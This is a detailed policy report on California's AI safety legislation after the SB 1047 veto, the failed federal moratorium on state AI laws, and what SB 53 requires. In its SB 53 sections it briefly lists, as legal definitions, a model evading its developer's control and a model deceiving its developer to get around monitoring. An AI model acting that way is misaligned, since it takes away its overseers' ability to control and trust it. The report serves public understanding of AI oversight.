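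Nobody can test Piper's prediction, because no broader bill on catastrophic risk reached the governor. But exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves out every model trained with less than 10^26 operations, so leaving out small models was not enough to make him reject a bill. He may have changed his mind after his own experts accepted compute as a first filter, or minded the threshold less because the duties attached to it were lighter.

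Newsom's veto message left out the opponents' best-known predictions. Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other California members of Congress had written to him about likely harm to open-source software, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Newsom did not mention open models or startups, or predict that companies would leave, but he warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. On the same day that he criticised the bill for ignoring smaller models, Nancy Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia".

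The veto also allowed a rough check on the claim that SB 1047 would have badly damaged the industry. Jennifer Barrera, who heads CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said that the bill would have put California's position as a hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". Mowshowitz argued that if investors had believed this, shares in AI companies should have risen as the bill's chances fell. On 17 September its chances on the betting site Polymarket dropped from 46% to 20%, and he found no substantial change in share prices. He also found none on the first trading day after the veto, although worries about the supply of quartz for chipmaking may have affected prices that day. This is fairly good evidence that investors did not expect the bill to do serious harm to Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry. It is much weaker evidence about startups, whose shares do not trade publicly.

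### The working group's report

Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify," meaning that developers know their own technology best but outsiders should be able to check their claims. They did not argue for or against any bill.

The argument began with how little the public knew. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 31% in 2024 for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for how people use their models. The argument then compared AI with industries that had hidden what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing doubt, and ExxonMobil cast doubt on climate projections although its own researchers had modelled global warming quite accurately. The conclusion from these cases was that publishing information is not enough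 if companies can distort it, so someone independent has to verify it.

Many companies' terms of service prohibited the testing that independent safety research requires. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work, and "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" supported the idea. It also noted that whistleblower law often protects only employees who report a crime or other legal violation. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports the breach may not be protected. The report proposed mandatory incident reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials could handle the volume.

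These proposals overlapped considerably with SB 1047's rules on disclosure, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers. But none of the report's eight principles included a shutdown capability or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, both of which had caused some of the fiercest arguments in 2024.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some thought the comparison with tobacco unfair, since AI companies already published safety reports and invited outside testing. The final report said the comparison was not meant to suggest that AI companies had the same motives, and that only time would show whether their public promises led to real accountability. Other commenters objected that AI auditing had no agreed standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. That is a serious problem for "trust but verify", because an unqualified auditor may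 create the same false sense of security that Newsom had warned about. The report also claimed that the industry could become more transparent "at minimal, if any, cost" to security, innovation and trade secrets. It argued that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, but did not estimate what publishing it would cost.

### Would another bill follow?

Hardly any named commentator predicted that the veto would end state regulation of frontier AI. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, came closest when he told KQED that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that "probably nobody's going to make them fix it" if their products caused chaos. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) described the effort as over only "for now", and Crowell & Moring told clients in *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* that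 California might still regulate. Even Andrew Ng, who opened his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!", warned that the fight over open source would continue.

Both sides expected a new bill. Wiener said he would work with the governor's group in the next session, and the bill's sponsors promised to keep campaigning. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* forecast a new version the following year. The new bill came in January 2025, when Wiener introduced SB 53. By June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025), and Illinois was considering a frontier bill with yearly outside audits. But no state had a frontier AI law in force yet, so it was too early to tell whether Marcus was right to doubt that anyone would make the companies act.

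People disagreed about whether the next bill would be stronger or weaker. A commentator writing as Teortaxes predicted that SB 1047 would "come back stronger" than the veto's supporters wanted. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill, and joked darkly that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA would shape the next one. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute expected the opposite, writing in October that the veto could lead to "more pragmatic" rules (Bailey, 2024, *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*).

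Bailey's forecast was more accurate for California. The early version of SB 53 included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047. Wiener did not add a requirement that developers publish safety frameworks until July, after the working group had reported. The Daily Journal's *California's AI laws are setting national trend* later called the final law a compromise that used some of the group's ideas.

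Mowshowitz read the veto message as a plan to regulate particular uses of AI, as the European Union does. He predicted that such rules would burden small companies and academics far more than SB 1047 would have, while doing almost nothing about catastrophic risks. He took Li's appointment as further evidence that the bill's opponents had won Newsom over. Dean Ball, an analyst who had opposed SB 1047, also warned against regulating particular uses.

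Bills of this kind did spread in early 2025. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, sharing Ball (2025) in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, wrote that a dozen state legislatures were considering heavy rules for both makers and users of AI. But some of the most prominent bills failed. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that Virginia's governor vetoed one, partly because of the burden on small firms, and that Connecticut's got no further than the state senate. Both resembled a Colorado law that predated Newsom's veto, so it is hard to attribute them to the veto. In California, the group that Li helped to lead recommended transparency from the developers of frontier models, which is much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted than to what he feared. By June 2025, Mowshowitz's prediction had partly come true nationally, but not in California.

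### Voluntary promises and Congress

Until a new law passed, Californians had to rely on the companies' voluntary commitments, which Wiener said "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the industry could not thrive without safety policies and some way of checking that companies follow them. He said Anthropic would look for a consensus in 2025.

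The first nine months gave some support to people with more faith in the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the warnings about weapons and cyberattacks themselves, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards under its own policy. However, the public could not easily check whether these reports were complete, and a company under commercial pressure could stop publishing them. It was therefore still unclear whether voluntary commitments would be enough, and nine months without a catastrophe could not have settled the question.

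Others hoped for federal action. Representative Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". The House Science Committee, where she was the senior Democrat, had recently advanced nine AI bills. But KQED reported that no committee had passed anything comparable to SB 1047 and that most political analysts saw the states as the only hope for aggressive regulation. Newsom had also counted on federal work, citing the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

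The analysts were right about this period. Mowshowitz had warned that if Donald Trump kept his promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, even basic transparency would depend on voluntary commitments. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by June Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Federal lawmakers were considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation when the working group published its final report that month, as Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted.

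## The federal moratorium and the 99 to 1 Senate vote

The ban on state AI laws that Congress was debating in June 2025 grew out of a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI regulation. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article from the last days before the Senate voted, traces the idea from there to Congress. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force raised the possibility of combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". By May he was one of the main House supporters of a moratorium that would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard.

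Most AI companies had asked for less than the moratorium Congress considered. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z all wanted federal law to override state AI laws. But Google also wanted a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" one. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium that covered only state laws on developing frontier models and would have ended once national standards existed. A tech lobbyist who opposed the measure in Congress told Obsolete that the sweeping version came from a16z, and described the firm's approach as "let's just ask for exactly what we want".

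### The House bill

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their text of the moratorium late on 11 May, as part of the tax and spending package that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The last category reached far beyond frontier models. The Senate's later text defined it as any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace human decisions.

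Before the House voted, the sponsors limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exemption would not have applied to a law like SB 1047, which relied on civil fines.

The moratorium also applied to laws already in force. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have blocked. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100. The counts probably differ because the moratorium's wording was so broad that people could not agree on which laws regulated AI.

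The House passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, since members were also voting on taxes, health care and much else. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee, later admitted that the moratorium's House backers "didn't socialize" the idea among Republicans, as IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reported.

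### The Byrd rule

An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the moratorium had little chance of getting them. Republicans therefore put it in a budget bill, which can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd rule stops parties from using reconciliation to pass policies unrelated to the budget.

Weil (2025) explained in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that this change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. A provision that doesn't change spending or revenue itself can stay if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. Any senator may object that a provision breaks the rule. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its procedures, usually reviews the bill beforehand,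 and the majority party usually drops whatever she advises against. Overturning a formal ruling takes 60 votes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the House text clearly failed the Byrd rule. It tied the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own computer systems, and Weil saw no reason why this spending would require states to stop enforcing AI laws for a decade. He compared the moratorium with two Democratic proposals from 2021, a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both would have affected the budget more directly, and the parliamentarian had advised against both. Weil saw three ways for Republicans to keep the moratorium, and expected none to work: hoping that no senator objected, pressuring or replacing the parliamentarian, or ignoring her advice.

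Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version on 5 June. It made the ban a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. The bill would have added $500 million to the fund. Cruz made the change because the House version would probably have broken the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

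More than two dozen House Democrats said the new version of the moratorium also broke the Byrd rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Don't Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium* (2025). The parliamentarian disagreed and cleared it on 21 June. Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades, was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He told Obsolete that he was "shocked by the initial ruling".

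The Senate parliamentarian reopened the question five days later. Cruz maintained that the moratorium applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that a court would most likely read the text as affecting all $42.45 billion. In her second ruling, the parliamentarian allowed the moratorium "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to a statement by Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

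The prediction that the Byrd rule would kill the moratorium was therefore wrong. Weil's narrower claim about the House text cannot be tested, because Cruz replaced that text before the ruling. The House Democrats were partly right, since the second ruling made Cruz separate the moratorium from the existing broadband money. The rule also greatly weakened the moratorium. The House had voted to ban every state from enforcing AI laws, but by the end of June a state could keep its laws by turning down a small grant.

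### What a state stood to lose

A state that accepted the new money would have lost the power to enforce most of its AI laws. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, disagreed about how much money a state would lose by enforcing them anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, the text would have let the Commerce Department take back the state's existing broadband grant too. Cruz's office said Cantwell was "still wrong".

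The wording of the last version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), supports Cantwell. It allowed the department to withdraw "grant funds awarded to" a state that took new money and then broke the conditions, and it did not limit the withdrawal to the new funds.

If Cantwell's reading was right, few states planning to regulate AI would have had a financial reason to accept. The last version reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating discounts on AI infrastructure, which left $475 million, or $9.5 million per state if divided equally among the 50. An equal share of the $42.45 billion is about $850 million, so an average state would have risked almost 90 times what it stood to gain.

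Congress had not decided how to divide the new money among states, which depended on broadband funding to very different degrees. According to Obsolete, Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts of BEAD money, but this equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's. The offer would therefore have tempted small rural states most, many of which were Republican and had little interest in regulating AI. California and New York, where legislators were working on frontier AI bills, could have refused more easily. Weil also warned that in many states a governor alone could accept the money and bind the state for years after leaving office.

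Arnold and Bullock thought that AI companies could probably also have used the moratorium in court, either to stop a state from enforcing an AI law or as a defence when a state sued them. Courts had interpreted similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act that way. If Arnold and Bullock were right, a state that took the money and then broke the conditions risked more than losing its grant, because judges might also have refused to apply its AI laws.

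| Version | Which states | Length | Federal money at stake for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 22 May | All | 10 years | None |
| First Senate text, 5 June | Those receiving broadband money, though Cruz said only those taking new money | 10 years | Share of $500 million, and possibly of $42.45 billion |
| After the second ruling, 27 June | Those taking new money | 10 years | Share of $500 million, with the older grant in dispute |
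| Blackburn-Cruz deal, 29 June | Those taking new money | 5 years, with exemptions | As in the previous version |

### What people expected in June

Some senior Republicans correctly doubted that the moratorium would survive, even after Cruz rewrote it. Vice President JD Vance said he "can go both ways" on it but added, "I don't think that's going to make it in the final bill." Senator John Cornyn, Cruz's fellow Texan, also had doubts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*.

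Technology companies spent heavily to support the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta. American Edge, a lobbying group backed by tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements for the measure. Even so, a political consultant who advised the opponents told Obsolete that the proposal had "gone a lot further than they imagined", and that companies had first wanted only to make state legislators wonder whether their AI bills would last. That did not work in New York, whose legislature passed the RAISE Act the same month.

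Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and warning that the country could end up with neither state action nor a national policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the usual argument against a patchwork of state laws, telling Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

State officials of both parties objected to the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against it. Forty attorneys general warned that it would cancel laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*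 reported that more than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress. Nobody can test their warnings because the moratorium never became law, but the letters showed Republican senators that their own states' leaders opposed it.

Forecasting sites offer little help in judging the moratorium's odds at the time. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, where people bet play money, one trader argued that the Senate would have to "effectively end the filibuster" to pass the moratorium, which Cruz's rewrite disproved. On Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), the crowd at one point gave the moratorium a 3% chance. The question opened on 6 June and that figure had not changed for a month, so it must date from after the Senate vote.

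### The five-year deal

Three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, reportedly asked Majority Leader John Thune to remove the moratorium. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice, and had long campaigned for laws on children's online safety. Cruz negotiated with her over the last weekend of June, and they agreed on a compromise on Sunday the 29th.

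The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also exempted "generally applicable" laws, with examples including child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's voice or likeness. But a law qualified only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Cantwell argued that social media companies would call any attempt to protect children an undue burden (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids and Consumers*). The Institute for Law & AI, whose analysis Obsolete summarised, also thought the text might fail to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt.

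The deal would not have protected frontier AI laws. A state that took the money could not have enforced a law placing "documentation" or "design" requirements specifically on AI models, and a transparency law for frontier developers consists largely of documentation requirements.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, about a day after making it. She said that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and that Congress should not block state laws before passing federal protections. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole moratorium.

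A few hours later Cruz withdrew the compromise. On the Senate floor he said that it would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its failure on China, Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors. Trump himself had said nothing specific in public about the moratorium, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July.

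### How close did it come?

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even if all 47 Democrats and independents voted to strike the moratorium, they would need four Republicans to join them. Three would only produce a tie, which defeats an amendment. A Democratic amendment on school vouchers failed 50 to 50 the same night.

After Blackburn abandoned the deal, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. If that count was right, the moratorium would have survived on a tie. Mike Davis, a conservative activist campaigning against it, replied that there were more than three. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns, so a fourth vote was quite possible.

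Blackburn's support would have helped Cruz, but his claim that the compromise would have passed "easily" is too strong, since Hawley and Paul still opposed the moratorium and Cramer and Scott were uncertain. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the five-year version might have passed narrowly.

People on both sides later described the result as close. Davis said that Google and Meta had the measure "in the bag" at ten on Monday morning, The Dallas Express reported, and he credited his own group and Steve Bannon's show with stopping it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if the measure might survive. The head count is better evidence than these accounts, because both sides had reasons to stress how close it was. A close result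 made the winners' campaign look more effective and gave the losers grounds to try again.

Opponents feared that even if they won the vote, Thune would restore the moratorium in a final package of Republican amendments, but he did not. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene promised to vote against the budget bill if it came back with the moratorium in it. The bill came back without it and passed the House by 218 votes to 214, so her opposition alone would not have defeated it.

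### What 99 to 1 measures

The Senate voted after the moratorium's supporters had given up. Cruz told the Senate that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote, in which senators call out yes or no and nobody records their names. Blackburn asked for a roll call, which is why there is a recorded count of 99 to 1.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's most vocal supporters, said that Republican leaders had planned a 100 to 0 vote. He said they wanted to reunite the party before the final vote on the budget bill, and that a unanimous result would also signal that the vote did not reflect senators' real opinions. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win for opponents". Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, accepted this explanation although he had opposed the moratorium. Chilson had an interest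 in making the defeat look smaller, but the voting record fits his account, since Cruz, who had designed the Senate version, voted to remove it.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote against removing the moratorium, but probably not because he supported it. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was opposing all amendments on principle, and Tillis had voted no in each of the six previous roll calls. He also opposed the budget bill as a whole.

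A more realistic estimate of the split over the moratorium is therefore about 50 to 50. Even that is weak evidence of support for or opposition to preemption in general, because many of the objections were to this particular measure. Some Republicans wanted to keep their own states' AI laws or objected to putting broadband grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed strong federal protections, and named the Kids Online Safety Act as a law that could override them.

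The vote is even weaker evidence of how senators viewed frontier AI laws. Mowshowitz noticed that the moratorium's opponents hardly ever mentioned catastrophic risk in public. They talked about children, musicians, privacy and the power of large technology companies. A senator could vote to protect a state's deepfake law without having an opinion on whether states should regulate frontier developers.

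The Senate vote only removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Congress enacted no new protection for state AI laws and remained free to override them later. Even so, Tamlyn Hunt, who was suing OpenAI in Hawaii over its safety commitments, argued in August that Congress had preserved the states' authority over AI by passing the bill without the moratorium, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025).

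### Was the idea dead?

Omer Tene described the moratorium's defeat in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. One of the idea's originators called the defeat "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy", and Obsolete agreed. In Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, blamed Republican hostility to large technology companies. If he was right, better wording alone would not overcome that hostility to a new version.

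Others expected another attempt. Mowshowitz thought that supporters had partly been gauging support for one, and warned that the political mood about AI changes every few months. Inside Privacy's title, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, also suggested that the proposal might return. Cruz had already indicated in May that he planned to put a similar provision in an ordinary bill, which would need 60 votes. A later Manifold market, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, put the chance of a broad moratorium taking effect by the end of 2029 at 34%, but only five people had traded on it.

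These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a ten-year ban with no federal rules might have had no political future even if preemption could still return as part of a federal AI law. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work together on "a new federal framework", and a senior Democratic aide told Axios that Congress now had to act. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had opposed the moratorium, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the states free to handle the rest.

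The way the deal collapsed made such a compromise harder. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for AI companies, told Axios that Blackburn's withdrawal had damaged trust in both chambers and "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the Kids Online Safety Act. A senior Democratic aide thought the 99 to 1 result showed that Cruz was a weak committee chairman. Any new attempt at preemption would probably have to go through his committee, and Blackburn was still part of the Senate majority he needed.

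## What SB 53 requires and what was predicted of it

On 8 July 2025, a week after the US Senate removed the moratorium, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to make large AI developers publish their safety practices. Legislators weakened the bill in early September and passed it a week later, by 57 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to San Francisco Public Press. Dean Ball, who had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser, gave the bill a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September (Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

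Most other predictions were about the law's effects after 1 January 2026, when it came into force. Some of them misdescribed what it requires.

### The risks it covers

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

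- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of the words about oversight, a gang that used a model as a hacking tool and directed every step would apparently fall outside the definition. The July draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

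### How a company's own rules become binding

Every large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

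The state does not prescribe the company's approach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If the company releases a model without those tests, it has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that made no such promise in its framework could release the same model without those tests and not break this rule.

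A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one. Read literally, the deadline lets a company follow a weaker framework for up to 30 days before publishing it.

Companies can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the attorney general the right to see the full version on request.

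### Reports to the public and to the state

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Many companies already publish a "system card" with each model, and they can include the required information there.

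Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The July draft would have made the assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The law lists four kinds:

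- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

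If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report before anyone has been harmed. If hackers copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards through training. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag" because the injuries come later.

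### False statements, whistleblowers and CalCompute

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules. They can sue if the company punishes them for reporting. Once an employee shows that the report contributed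 to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Other employees have weaker protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out that older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore be protected when reporting that the company had ignored its framework, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law.

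SB 53 also creates a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The group must report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Transformer called the cluster "likely unfeasible".

### How large is the maximum fine?

Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. They apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

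The maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. The same share of a $60,000 annual income is $120. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.01% of that revenue, or about 53 minutes' worth.

A company could commit several violations at once, and the law does not specify how to count them. Ten maximum fines would cost the smaller company 2% of its revenue and the larger one 0.1%.

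The gain from breaking a promise could easily be larger than one fine. Suppose the $10 billion company expects a new model to add 1% to its revenue, or $100 million a year. If it skipped a week of promised tests and released the model a week earlier, it would earn about $1.9 million more, almost twice the maximum fine for one violation. It would still risk bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws.

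SB 1047's fines would have been much larger than SB 53's, but they would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine for a broken promise even if it hurt nobody.

### What legislators removed

The bill was strongest in mid-July, after Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added to it. The committee's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes that version. Its 11 September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists what had been removed by the time of the final votes.

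| Subject | July draft, as amended in committee | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | $1 million |
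| Time to correct minor violations | 30 days | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees in safety roles |

The most important provision lost was the requirement for annual independent audits. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own rules and whether those rules were clear enough to judge compliance. The committee had compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It chose 2030 as the start date to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

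The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July to spare startups, and legislators had raised it to $500 million by September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected that the bill now neglected small companies with dangerous models. They accurately quoted the governor's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a company's size, though the businesses these three groups represented would have gained little from a wider law.

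San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had cut the maximum fine to a tenth of its earlier level. That is true of the highest tier in the July version, which was for developers that repeatedly and knowingly put lives at risk. The July maximum for a first offence of that kind was already $1 million. For a late document that endangered nobody, it was $10,000, and the company could avoid the fine by publishing within the 30 days. The final law has no separate limit for minor violations, which is why the trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". But a court would have to consider severity, so a fine that large for a late document is unlikely.

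Nobody has publicly taken credit for the September cuts. Wiener's spokesman said they resulted from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, and that Anthropic had given technical help. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. A year earlier, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who advised Californian legislators, told a US Senate hearing that lobbyists arrive "at the 11th hour" and turn well-intentioned language into "something that is meaningless". San Francisco Public Press later presented this as a prediction of what happened to SB 53. Harris was right about the late weakening, but whether the result was meaningless depended on what companies and the state did with it.

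### "Does a little, not enough"

Several critics expected SB 53 to be weakly enforced, chiefly because nobody would check whether companies kept their promises. Transformer wrote in early September that the bill had become more "trust" than "verify", and that catching violations would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November that the state would have to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases".

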